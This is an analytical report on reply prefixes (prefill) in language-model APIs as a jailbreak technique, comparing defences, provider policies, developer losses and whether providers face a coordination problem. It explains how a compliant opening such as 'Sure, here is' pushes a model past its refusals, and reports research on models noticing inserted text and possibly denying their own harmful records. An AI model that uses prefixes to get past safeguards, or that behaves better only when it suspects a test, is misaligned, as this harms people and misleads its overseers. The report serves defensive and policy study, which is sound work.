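The final system might therefore have been lucky and be no more robust than the oldest one, though it matches the oldest one's robustness at a small fraction of the cost. None of these systems is unbreakable. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

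The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepts reply prefixes, so Anthropic was running its best published classifiers alongside the prefix feature when it decided to withdraw the feature from Claude Opus 4.6. It probably did so because the classifiers in both studies look for information about weapons of mass destruction, and its complaint about misuse of prefixes was not limited to that. A company can write a constitution for another subject, but each new subject needs its own training data and causes more false refusals.

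A more general filter could detect the attack instead of the topic. Li and colleagues propose a detector that checks for a manipulative relationship between the prompt and the prefix, which they found more effective than conventional content filters. The detector needs both because "Sure, here is" is harmless on its own and becomes suspicious only after a request that the model would refuse. It can act before the model generates any tokens. But it doesn't stop attacks that use no prefix, and an attacker can keep rewording the prefix until the detector lets it through.

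### Accepting only some prefixes

A provider could also keep the feature and limit who uses it or what they write.

The limit closest to existing practice is to allow only prefixes that set a format. The API could accept only a short fixed list of prefixes, such as an opening brace or bracket. That would still allow the JSON example from Anthropic's guide, and checking a prefix against a list takes almost no computation. Anthropic's forced tool calls already work in a similar way, since the company's own servers write the opening.

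The list would have to be strict, because developers who could write their own headings or field names could put a promise to comply inside the formatting. INSEP's pool of openings includes headings and code blocks because these can also lead a model into an answer. Even a lone brace, which conveys no agreement, replaces the model's first token. No test described here measures how often a single brace gets past a refusal, and a provider would want to know that before relying on the list.

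A length limit is easier to explain to developers but would protect much less, since most of a prefix's effect on Llama-2 came from its first five tokens. "Sure, here is" would fit under almost any limit that developers found useful. A limit would stop the very long prefixes that defeat Qi and colleagues' training, so it could make sense alongside that training. Length limits appear to be only a possibility at present.

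The provider could instead reserve prefixes for customers it has vetted. Anthropic has already limited a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners, and its own auditor kept access to prefixes on Opus 4.6. None of the providers' policies described so far includes such an exception for outside customers.

The commenter who opposed Sanders's proposal suggested giving researchers broader access, including to "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse. Researchers would not need a prefix to get past refusals in these models, but they could not use them to study how the ordinary model behaves after a prefix. Vetting also leaves the provider exposed to stolen accounts and to customers who misuse their access.

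### How the options compare

| Measure | What it covers | Main cost | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against prefixes | Any topic, but less reliable for long or unfamiliar prefixes | A training run and a few more false refusals | Remains in the model until someone trains it away |
| Reopening the turn mid-reply | Prefixes of any length tested | Extra processing | The user can leave it out |
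| Constitutional Classifiers | Any method of attack, on chosen topics | About 1% more compute and some false refusals | The user can leave them out |
| Prompt and prefix detector | Prefixes on any topic | False alarms, rate unknown | The user can leave it out |
| List of formatting prefixes | Most prefixes, on any topic | Developers lose all other prefixes | No effect |
| Length limit | Long prefixes only | Developers lose long prefixes | No effect |
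| Vetted access | Prefixes from unvetted customers | Reviewing customers | No effect |
| Full removal | All partial-turn prefills, on any topic | Developers lose the whole feature | No effect |

Training is the only one of these defences that stays in a model after its weights are published, but brief fine-tuning can undo it. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmful examples for 100 steps. Its harm score afterwards was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. Training against prefixes therefore mainly stops people who wouldn't try anything harder than a prefix.

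For a model that only its provider can run, the main choice is between removing the feature and using classifiers. Removing the feature stops one technique on every topic, while a classifier can stop any technique but only on the topics it has learned. On weapons of mass destruction, classifiers have withstood thousands of hours of attacks with little downside. They also work against invented conversation histories and reworded prompts, which a ban on prefixes does not stop. Sanders's premise that removal is needed is therefore weakest for this topic.

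The premise is stronger for harms that no classifier covers, such as many kinds of fraud and harassment. For these, the provider has to rely on the model's own refusals, which training has not yet made dependable after a prefix. Anthropic's mitigations for Claude Opus 4 did not fully remove this weakness. The results for INSEP, one of the published methods, come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and from fairly weak prefixes. A provider that wanted to keep the feature for these topics could combine such training with a strict list of formatting prefixes, but nobody has reported testing that combination.

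## What developers and researchers lose

How much developers lose from a ban depends on how well other tools can replace prefixes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists replacements for five common uses and argues that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefixes unnecessary. On Claude 4.6 and later models, requests that end in an assistant message now return a 400 (invalid request) error.

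### Fixed formats

For JSON and similar formats, Anthropic advises developers to describe the structure in the prompt first and to retry if the reply doesn't match. Developers who need a guarantee can use structured outputs. To sort text into categories, a developer can define a field that accepts only the valid labels.

To compare the methods, suppose a book club's program receives the sentence "I've just finished Frankenstein, which Mary Shelley published in 1818" and needs the title, author and year as JSON.

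The developer starts the reply with the prefix `{"title": "` and the model continues with `Frankenstein", "author": "Mary Shelley", "year": 1818}`. The prefix guarantees only the name of the first field. The model could still call the last field "published", put the year in quotation marks or add a remark after the closing brace.

With an instruction, the developer asks for an object with three named fields and nothing else. The program checks the reply and tries again if it is invalid. If 2% of replies are invalid and the failures are independent, the chance of three in a row is

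0.02³ = 0.000008

or eight in a million. The real figure would probably be higher, since a sentence that confuses the model once may well confuse it again.

With structured outputs, the developer supplies a schema with two text fields and a whole number for the year. A complete reply will then have the right fields and types, though the values can still be wrong. If the sentence didn't mention a year, a schema that requires a whole number would push the model to invent one, so the developer has to allow an empty value.

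| Method | What is certain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The name of the first field | Later fields, or text after the object |
| Instruction with retries | Nothing on a single attempt | Any part of the format, though rarely |
| Structured outputs | All field names and types | Invented values where the schema allows no blank |

Structured outputs are better than a prefix for producing JSON, but they help less with other formats. According to the O'Reilly article, the underlying technique could also enforce XML, valid chess moves or a story that avoids certain letters, but most APIs offer it only for JSON. The article adds that forcing a model to write JSON may make its answers worse. A prefix can start any kind of text, including a table or a poem.

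### Introductions and characters

Developers also used prefixes such as "Here is the requested summary:" to skip the model's introduction. Anthropic now recommends instructing the model to answer directly and giving it examples of phrases to avoid. If the model still writes an introduction, the developer's code can delete it. This works well when the program waits for the whole reply, but a program that displays text as the model writes it would have to hold back the first sentence until it could tell whether to show it.

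Anthropic lists no replacement for reply prefixes in role-play. Its earlier guide recommended starting replies with the character's name in square brackets, which could keep Claude in character through long conversations. Its nearest current advice is to set the role in the system prompt and put reminders in user messages. But the system prompt may be hundreds of messages back when the model starts to slip out of character, while a prefix comes right before the model's first word in every reply. A developer can ask the model to write the name itself, but a drifting model may also omit it. Anthropic published no measurements of how much the name helped, so the size of this loss is unknown.

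### Interrupted replies

Resuming an interrupted reply is the use that the replacements reproduce least well. Suppose a model reaches its length limit halfway through a long program. With a prefix, the developer sends back the first k tokens and the model draws the next one from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

which is the distribution it would have used without the interruption. Anthropic's replacement is a new user message, u, that quotes the end of the interrupted text and asks the model to carry on. The model then starts a fresh reply, z, from

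P(z₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ, u)

The new reply may open with a remark about continuing, repeat a line or change the indentation. The developer then has to join the two pieces, which is awkward if the first stopped mid-word. Anthropic also suggests retrying the whole request, which avoids the join but makes the user wait and the developer pay again.

According to the O'Reilly article, developers would also lose the ability to keep the first three paragraphs of an answer and have the model rewrite only the fourth. Some search methods depend on the same ability. Speculative rejection, for instance, starts many replies, drops the weak ones early and finishes only the most promising.

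### Reminders and unnecessary refusals

Some developers used prefixes to remind the model of important context during a long conversation. Developers can move these reminders to the user's message with little loss. The main drawback is that the model may mistake a reminder for something the user said and respond to it. An agent can also fetch the context through a tool, or the software can restore it when it condenses an old conversation.

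Anthropic also acknowledges that developers used prefixes to get around unnecessary refusals. It advises them to write a clear prompt, saying that Claude is now much better at judging what to refuse, but gives no error rate to support this.

Developers can no longer use a prefix to override the refusal of a legitimate request, though they can still explain their purpose or rephrase. The API cannot allow this use while blocking jailbreaks, because a toxicology student and a poisoner could send the same question with the same prefix. Prefixes were never much help against false alarms from safety classifiers, which can block a reply even when the model does not refuse.

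### Broken agents

The change also affected developers who may never have meant to use a prefix. In an agent framework, which runs a model repeatedly and passes it the results of its actions, the stored conversation can end in an assistant message, for example because one agent has handed its work to another. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, such conversations no longer worked on its newest models.

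Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that conversations ending in an assistant turn had caused "silent failures or malformed requests" in its framework. The April 2 update checks whether the chosen model accepts prefixes and, if it doesn't, adds a user message to the end of the conversation. The check covers Claude on Anthropic's API, on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and through LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many providers. Developers didn't have to change their settings.

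The update fixes the agents but doesn't restore prefixes. Once the framework has added a user message, a deliberate prefix becomes a full-turn prefill. The model would not continue the text, and the developer would see no error.

Agno does not report how many users were affected, and one framework is limited evidence about the others. In maintained software, the repair looks like a small, one-time task. Abandoned projects and private code may have stayed broken for longer.

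### The argument for more control

The O'Reilly article opposes the restriction, arguing that people blame models for unreliability that is partly the fault of APIs that withhold ways to control and check them. Besides prefixes, these APIs withhold the model's full reasoning and the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens, which help a developer see when an answer was close to a guess. Open-weight models provide all of this. The article concludes that withholding these features is a policy choice, since offering them would cost providers almost nothing, and that developers may move to open models if closed ones stay so restricted.

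The article also argues that a restriction meant to prevent misuse may cause another kind of harm, because developers now use models in medicine and law, where an unreliable answer can hurt someone. It doesn't measure how often this happens. Such harm would probably be uncommon for formatting, given the replacements described above. The argument is more convincing for the reasoning and the probabilities, which have no close substitute.

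The article grants that prefixes could make prompt injection easier, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It responds that many companies already screen prompts with classifiers and could screen prefixes too. But prompt injection is the lesser concern here, because the developer normally sets the prefix, and the danger is that the developer is the attacker. Screening also helps against that, mostly on topics the classifier covers.

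The article also proposes a separate, more advanced API for developers who want these controls, so that the ordinary one can stay simple. Unless the provider also vetted its users, this would not stop attackers, because they would choose the advanced API.

### What researchers use prefixes for

Researchers want prefixes partly to study worrying behaviour that is so rare they might not see it in thousands of conversations. By inserting text, they can start the model partway through an act of sabotage, for example, and see whether it continues. Wang and colleagues list other uses, including jailbreak studies, experiments on a model's persona, and research on AI control, which develops ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. Some control methods edit or replace the output of a model that nobody fully trusts.

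Anthropic's own auditor could still use partial-turn prefills on Opus 4.6, but outside researchers can't repeat that part of the audit. They also can't measure how well the newer models themselves resist a prefix, as opposed to how well the API blocks it. That resistance would matter if someone stole a model's parameters, because the thief could set any prefix.

A search by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how restricted access already is. Looking for models that would continue an unfinished reply, they tried 75 combinations of model and provider from 14 developers. Each had to continue three harmless unfinished sentences, such as "I prefer coffee because I", without starting again. Only 23 did so all three times. Eight remained after a further check that the models had stable preferences. The newest Claude model among them was Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 appears only in their experiments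 with finished turns.

Outside researchers lose the ability to check a company's claims about its best closed models under the same conditions as the company's own staff. They can still write full-turn prefills for the newest Claude models, which is enough to test whether a model continues a course of action it appears to have begun. They can also use older Claude models while these remain available, or set any prefix on an open-weight model, as Struppek and colleagues did with 50 of them.

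### When the model notices

One weakness of these tests is that the model may realise it didn't write the inserted text. To find out how often this happens, Wang and colleagues needed questions that no model would refuse, since a refusal could be mistaken for recognition. They used 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time.

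They then inserted text that argued for the other option. This text was unfinished reasoning, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model responded, they asked whether it had written all of its side of the conversation, and allowed only the answers "me" and "not me".

In a deliberately restrictive test, in which the models couldn't reason before answering, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and never identified its own text as inserted. Four of the eight models detected almost none. With the most favourable method of questioning, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning.

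In a more realistic test, the inserted messages showed the model taking seriously harmful actions, and Opus 4.5 said 88% of these records were not its own. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had no genuine records of the model behaving so badly, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny its own misconduct. On a set of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 denied most of its own successful work, which suggests that a denial doesn't always mean the model has recognised a forgery.

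A model that notices may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose it continues a harmful action 10% of the time when it believes the record and 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it notices 35% of the insertions, the test will show a rate of

0.35 × 1% + 0.65 × 10% ≈ 6.9%

If the model notices 88%, the rate drops to about 2.1%, and it looks almost five times safer than it is. The distortion may be smaller in practice, because a model that notices an alteration when asked may not act on it. When the researchers told models to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever pointed out the alteration unprompted, and they rarely did.

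Opus 4.5 noticed inserted text most often when it was unfinished reasoning (35%) and least often when it was a complete earlier reply (9%). Inserting complete earlier replies, which Anthropic still permits, may therefore give more trustworthy results in some tests than the method it withdrew. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the inserted reasoning had to go into the visible reply, where it may have looked out of place.

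### The objection that removal is poor value

In evhub's thread, the commenter who thought other defences offered better value than removal also argued that AI companies shouldn't generally put jailbreak resistance ahead of other concerns, except as practice for future problems. In the commenter's view, a company learns little it could use later from removing an API feature.

The commenter also tentatively thought that the world might be better off if companies offered the public helpful-only models alongside their ordinary ones. Anyone who believes that will see little value in making the ordinary models harder to jailbreak. The commenter's main doubt was that this might lead people to expect helpful-only versions of much more powerful models, which would be a mistake to release.

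The commenter thought that if companies held themselves to the standard of doing clearly more good than harm, they would probably need strong jailbreak resistance once models became somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons. But the commenter expected companies to abandon that standard when it mattered most. Applied to existential risks, such as human extinction, it would require a cumulative risk below roughly 0.25%, which a company could probably achieve only by shutting down. The commenter was therefore unsure why anyone should insist on the standard for smaller harms, even ones costing $30 billion a year, if doing so made the largest risks worse. The commenter expected measures like removing prefixes to reduce direct harm now but increase the largest risks in the long term.

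The reply includes no explanation of how removing prefixes would raise long-term risk. It would most plausibly do so if outside researchers then found fewer dangerous tendencies in the models they can test. A provider could prevent much of this by giving vetted researchers access to prefixes. The argument about priorities is also weaker for this measure than for most, because rejecting a type of request takes very little staff time away from other safety work.

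The claim about value has become harder to judge since 2025. Classifiers now cost much less to run, which makes them a more attractive alternative to removing developers' control over prefixes. But if Anthropic is right that newer models rarely need a prefix, removing that control also does less harm than it used to.

The main counter-argument is that jailbreaks become more dangerous as models become more capable, and the commenter partly accepted it. Besides the point about biological weapons, the commenter thought an ordinary cost-benefit test probably already favoured improving jailbreak resistance, while giving researchers helpful-only access, over leaving resistance as it was.

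*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, supports the concern about stakes. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, but Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. An attacker who jailbreaks a stronger model therefore gets a model that was more capable to begin with and that keeps more of its capability. The strongest attack on deployed classifiers evaded them almost every time with hardly any loss of ability, which is a reason not to rely on classifiers alone.

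Higher stakes strengthen the case for jailbreak resistance in general more than the case for this measure. A ban is worth its cost if

N × Δp × H > C

where N is the number of people attempting serious misuse, Δp is how much the ban lowers each one's chance of success, H is the average harm from a success, and C is the cost to developers and researchers. More capable models increase H, but a ban still achieves little if Δp is close to zero. In the earlier example with three routes, Δp was 0.34 in one case and 0.02 in the other, a gap that even a tenfold rise in H would not make up.

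In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, the company described the jailbreak behind the order as potential, narrow and "non-universal". Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, arguing that some unlock only minor misbehaviour while others make a model much more dangerous. The order shows how much harm even a reportedly narrow jailbreak can do to a provider. Anthropic had already stopped accepting prefixes on models of that generation when the order came.

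## Which providers allow reply prefixes

OpenAI does not let developers write the start of a reply for its models to continue, and Anthropic no longer does on its newer models. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI document ways to do it. Google and xAI, which makes the Grok models, document neither a way to do it nor a rule against it.

The four companies that offer prefixes use almost the same format. The developer ends the message list with an assistant message and adds a flag to it. The flag is called `prefix` in Mistral's documentation and DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, and `partial` in Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode* and Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode*. The flag makes the server continue the message instead of starting a new reply, which avoids the ambiguity that complicated TrendAI's results for GPT-4o.

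Hosts, which run other companies' models or pass requests on to them, publish their own documentation. OpenRouter's *API Reference* describes prefixes for the many models available through OpenRouter. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* covers Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several companies. The table's information on Gemini comes from Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which sets out rules for all Gemini 3.x models, and its information on Grok comes from xAI's API documentation.

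In the third column, "accepted" means that developers can send the model's earlier replies themselves, so they can invent some. The dates are those of the documentation or statement.

| Provider | Partial-turn prefill | Full-turn history | Stated reason | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disabled, according to Sanders | Accepted, according to Sanders | Safety | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Rejected from Claude 4.6 on, accepted by earlier models | Accepted | Newer models rarely need it (developer guide); misuse (system card) | November 24, 2026 |
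| Google (Gemini 3.x) | Not documented | Accepted | Not documented | October 25, 2026 |
| xAI | Not documented | Accepted | Not documented | August 6, 2026 |
| Mistral | Accepted | Accepted | Enforcing a format, avoiding hallucinations | December 3, 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Accepted, in beta | Covered in a separate guide | Forcing the model to write code | June 3, 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen) | Accepted, on many models only with reasoning off | Not covered in the partial-mode guide | Continuing code or text seamlessly | November 30, 2026 |
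| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Accepted | Accepted | Controlling format, keeping a character consistent | August 24, 2026 |
| OpenRouter | Documented, but depends on the model's provider | Accepted | Guiding how a model responds | June 7, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Documented for Claude, but newer Claude models reject it | Accepted | Constraining part of the reply | March 11, 2026 |

The OpenAI row has the weakest support because it relies on an employee's 2025 comments, though TrendAI's 2026 overview also lists OpenAI as blocking prefixes.

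Missing documentation doesn't show that a provider bans reply prefixes. Li and colleagues and TrendAI both attacked earlier Gemini models with prefixes, and often succeeded. Those results may not apply to Google's current models, and Google published a separate guide to API changes for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released on October 13, 2026.

### Anthropic's withdrawal

Anthropic used to promote prefilling as a distinctive feature of Claude. In a guide from the time of Claude 2.1, it called prefilling a "unique ability" and wrote that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" the model's performance when it was not behaving as expected. Anthropic was still promoting the feature in July 2025, months after Sanders proposed removing it, and had added to the guide that "a little prefilling goes a long way".

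There was already one exception. Developers could not combine a prefix with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

Anthropic stopped accepting reply prefixes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The release notes described this as a breaking change, meaning it could stop existing programs from working. The entry mentioned the 400 error and listed alternatives, but included no reason for the change. Every model generation since has also rejected prefixes. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic still included among its current models in November 2026, predates the change and still accepts them.

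Anthropic has published two reasons for restricting reply prefixes. In its developer guide, it says that models now follow instructions better, and in the system card for Opus 4.6, it cites misuse of earlier models.

The explanations are compatible, and each suits its audience. Developers reading a migration guide want to know how to manage without the feature, while readers of a system card want to know about risks. But the developer guide mainly explains why removing the feature does little harm. If only a few customers still needed prefixes, Anthropic could have left the feature in place for them. Misuse better explains why it removed the feature even though this broke their programs.

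The misuse explanation does not account for why Anthropic kept the feature on the models that people misused. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid breaking programs built for those models, or judged that misuse of a less capable model mattered less. Either would be a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic has given neither as a reason.

Reasoning may also have been a factor. Claude models from 4.6 on can decide when and how long to think, and a prefix that starts the final answer leaves no obvious place for thinking before it. Alibaba seems to have had the same problem, since it offers partial mode on many Qwen models only when reasoning is off.

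This difficulty can be overcome, though. Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Partial Mode* describes how a developer can have Kimi K3 resume an interrupted answer by sending back the model's earlier reasoning along with the unfinished text. Anthropic could presumably have built something similar, or allowed prefixes only with thinking off. Removing prefixes was therefore not technically necessary, though convenience may have made it more attractive.

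The newer models can still continue a prefix. Anthropic's own auditor used prefixes on Opus 4.6, and forced tool calls on Opus 5 depend on them. In the documentation, "no longer supported" means that the API no longer accepts prefixes from customers.

### Why OpenAI disabled prefixes

Sanders, in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, and the OpenAI engineer TrendAI quotes both gave safety as the reason for the restriction, so it is fairly clearly deliberate. Neither said how much misuse OpenAI had seen or expected, or whether OpenAI had considered other defences.

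An older OpenAI interface allowed something similar. In an October 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI Raw Prompting/Response Prefixing*, a user building a benchmark wanted a model to continue an answer the user had started. Another user replied that OpenAI's chat models didn't support this, and that the newest model that did was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, through the Completions endpoint, which OpenAI already considered legacy.

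That endpoint continues a single block of text, so a developer can write both the question and the start of the answer. But the user who suggested it explained that the model was "just autocompleting" and not really interpreting the speaker labels. The endpoint was therefore a poor substitute for a prefix in a chat model, both for the benchmark and for an attacker who wanted one of OpenAI's better models.

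### Companies that encourage prefixes

Mistral promotes prefixes more actively than any other company in the table. Its *Prefix Use Cases* describes an assistant meant to talk like a pirate and always answer in French. When a user writes in English, some models have trouble staying in French, even if the system prompt tells them to. Starting the reply with a short French sentence makes them do so much more reliably. Mistral then replaces the whole system prompt with a three-word prefix, "Assistant Pirate Français", to save tokens, but warns that a prefix alone can produce unpredictable answers.

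Mistral also recommends prefixes as a defence against jailbreaks. In its example, a user's message tells the model to forget its instructions and be aggressive. Mistral found that a system prompt asking for respectful answers was easy to get around. Starting the reply with a promise to answer carefully and respectfully made the attack much harder, and sometimes almost impossible.

Mistral's defence uses the same mechanism that attackers exploit, but to prevent harmful replies rather than produce them. Qi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they forced a base Llama model, which had no refusal training, to open with an apology. Mistral gives no success rates and demonstrated the defence on Mixtral 8x7B, an old model, so it is hard to tell how much protection a developer would get today.

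Still, the example shows that banning prefixes has a drawback Sanders's proposal leaves out. A company that runs a public chatbot may face more risk from its users than it poses to the model's provider. A ban takes a safeguard away from that company to stop other developers from attacking the model.

At the end of the guide, Mistral notes that developers can use the same principle "to make the model answer in scenarios it would normally refuse". It presents this as evidence of the feature's flexibility and doesn't mention any risk.

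The other three companies concentrate on ordinary programming. DeepSeek's example opens a block of Python code and tells the API to stop when the block closes, so the developer receives only the code. Developers must send such requests to a separate address for beta features, so DeepSeek could withdraw the option without changing its main service. However, any developer can use that address with an ordinary API key.

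Alibaba calls code completion the core use of its partial mode. It also recommends the mode for finishing replies cut off by a length limit or a timeout, the use for which Anthropic's replacement works least well. Partial mode also works with images. In one example, the developer supplies a photograph and the first words of a social media caption, and the model writes the rest.

Moonshot's guide to JSON closely resembles Anthropic's old one. Both use a product called the SmartHome Mini and an opening brace as the prefix. For role-play, developers can put a character's name in a separate field, which Moonshot treats as part of the prefix. Developers who move from Claude to Kimi would therefore recover most of what they lost. That possibility may discourage other providers from removing the feature, which is part of the coordination problem.

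### Why a rule may not carry over to another cloud

A provider blocks prefixes with a check in the software that receives requests, not in the model's parameters. When another company serves the same model, prefixes are therefore blocked only if requests to that company also go through such a check. That company might run the provider's software, write an equivalent check, or pass requests to the provider's servers.

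For Claude, the rule does seem to apply on other companies' platforms too. Agno applies its fix for Claude 4.6 and later models on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as on Anthropic's own API. A user of Google's Antigravity coding tool also reported in *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, that sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 failed partway through with an error about prefills.

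Hosts' documentation is a less reliable guide. In March 2026, a month after Opus 4.6 came out, AWS still explained how to prefill Claude on Bedrock and did not mention that the newest models did not accept prefills. The instructions were correct for the older Claude models that Bedrock also offered. By June, AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* used Sonnet 4.6 in its examples and listed multi-turn conversations, but not prefilling, among the supported features.

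AWS's instructions for Claude show that Bedrock had no general ban on reply prefixes. When Bedrock rejected prefixes for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B in TrendAI's tests, it was probably applying a rule specific to those models or to the interface TrendAI used.

Error messages can be even more misleading. Anthropic rejects prefixes on every model from Claude 4.6 on. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn asked the data company Databricks why its service refused a prefix for Claude Opus 4.7. The error message attributed the refusal to the model, but cormierjohn believed that Anthropic's own API accepted such requests. A Databricks employee agreed, said that the company's proxy was rejecting them before they reached Claude, and suggested sending them directly to Anthropic. The proxy may well have had its own check, but Anthropic would have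 rejected the requests anyway.

OpenRouter's example of a prefix could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 supports prefixes. The example ends with an assistant message that breaks off after "my best guess is". But OpenRouter forwards requests to each model's provider, so it cannot make OpenAI continue a turn that OpenAI's servers treat as finished. The model will most likely write a new reply, which may or may not fit the unfinished sentence. Similarly, LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Anthropic as one of three providers that support prefixes, but now only Anthropic's older models do.

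Those older models may remain available longer on other companies' cloud platforms than on Anthropic's own API. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, the companies that run these platforms set their own retirement dates. An attacker might therefore still find a Claude model that accepts prefixes after Anthropic has stopped serving it.

### Models that people run themselves

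Hosts have more freedom with open-weight models because they can write the serving software themselves. Groq, which runs such models, recommends prefixes for getting concise code, and Huawei Cloud supports them for code, stories and automatic email replies. Alibaba's partial mode works with some Kimi and DeepSeek models as well as Alibaba's own. If DeepSeek removed prefixes from its API, developers could still use them with its published models elsewhere.

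They could also run a model on their own computer, without a host. llama.cpp is a widely used program for doing this, and its server imitates the format of OpenAI's API. *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API* (matteoserva, 2025), a change that the project accepted, made the server continue the assistant's message when a request ends with one. Anyone who installs the program can therefore send prefixes in OpenAI's format to a model that OpenAI doesn't control.

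The software that comes with an open-weight model is sometimes more restrictive than its maker's API. On Kimi K3's download page, a user pointed out that the code Moonshot AI supplies with the model has no partial mode. The code treats a final assistant message as finished and opens a new one, as an API that allows only full-turn prefills would. The user asked Moonshot to add partial mode, but anyone running K3 can edit the code to leave the last turn open.

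## Whether providers face a coordination problem

Sanders claimed that all the major providers disabling prefilling is a plausible "race to top" equilibrium, in which no company has a reason to allow it again while the others keep it disabled. Sanders called providers that still allow prefilling "defectors" and claimed that the longer they remain, "the likelier that everyone gives up and serves models in less safe configurations".

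Both claims depend on how a company's gains and losses from banning prefixes change with what its rivals do. Neither follows from the evidence on jailbreaks, because even if prefixes were very dangerous, each company could have good reason to ban them on its own, and nobody would need to coordinate.

### Three games

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns of a race to the bottom, in which AI companies spend less on safety because their rivals might do the same. It treats this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

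Suppose there are two providers, and cooperating means rejecting prefixes. A provider's payoff is a if both restrict, b if it restricts while the other allows, c if it allows while the other restricts, and d if both allow. If it thinks the other will restrict with probability p, restricting pays when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The payoffs below are invented. They stand for everything the company cares about, including revenue, legal risk and any wish to prevent harm.

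| Game | Both restrict (a) | Restrict alone (b) | Allow alone (c) | Both allow (d) | When restricting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Never |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | If p is at least 2/3 |
| No dilemma | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Always |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each provider does better by allowing prefixes, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other restricts them, and 2 instead of 0 if the other allows them. Both therefore allow prefixes and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both restricted them.

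The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here each provider does best by matching its rival, so it is stable for both to restrict prefixes or for both to allow them. If p is the probability that the rival restricts, restricting has an expected value of 4p and allowing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 2/3.

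In the last game, restricting is worth one point more than allowing regardless of the other provider's choice.

Sanders claims that all companies restricting prefixes is an equilibrium, and that a holdout would give others a reason to stop restricting. Both claims can be true only in the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would have a reason to allow prefixes even if all the others restricted them, so the first claim would be false. If restricting were best for each company whatever the others did, the second would be false, because a holdout wouldn't change anyone else's best choice. In the stag hunt, a holdout matters because it changes what companies expect of each other. If a provider's confidence that its rival will restrict falls from 80% to 60%, allowing prefixes becomes its better choice.

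Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which improves the prospects for cooperation. Suppose each provider in the prisoner's dilemma restricts prefixes until the other allows them, then allows them permanently. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next period relative to this one. Restricting forever is worth 4 / (1 − δ), and allowing prefixes now is worth 5 + 2δ / (1 − δ). Restricting is better whenever δ exceeds 1/3, so even fairly short-sighted companies could keep restricting. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. The threat is odd, though, because a provider would punish its rival by making its own models easier to jailbreak.

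If providers agreed to restrict prefixes, it would at least be easy to spot any that broke the agreement. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may struggle to tell whether others are keeping to a safety agreement, but any developer could check this one by sending a harmless unfinished sentence as the prefix and seeing whether the model continues it.

None of the three games describes a company that would rather everyone allowed prefixes. Mistral may be one, since it promotes them as a useful feature and even as a defence against jailbreaks. Its payoffs might be (2, 0, 5, 4), in the same order as in the table. As in the prisoner's dilemma, Mistral would do better by allowing prefixes whatever the other company did. Unlike in that game, it would be worse off if both companies restricted them than if both allowed them, so more trust between companies would not change its decision.

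Competition over prefixes may not be harmful. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, as Askell and colleagues observe, but it benefits their customers. Competition to offer prefixes similarly benefits developers if removing the feature would prevent hardly any harm. This competition is a race to the bottom only if the feature's marginal harm outweighs what developers gain from it.

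### What changes the payoffs

Customer demand makes the providers' situation more like a prisoner's dilemma. If many developers would switch companies to keep prefixes, a provider that is alone in restricting them loses a lot of business, while one that is alone in allowing them gains customers. The O'Reilly article warns of such a loss, in which developers may move to open models, but gives no figures on how many would.

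Good substitutes have the opposite effect. If structured outputs and better instruction-following leave few developers caring about prefixes, the values in the prisoner's dilemma change. Restricting alone might be worth 3 instead of 0, and allowing alone 3 instead of 5, which gives the game with no dilemma. Anthropic in effect claims that this has happened when it tells developers that its newer models rarely need a prefix.

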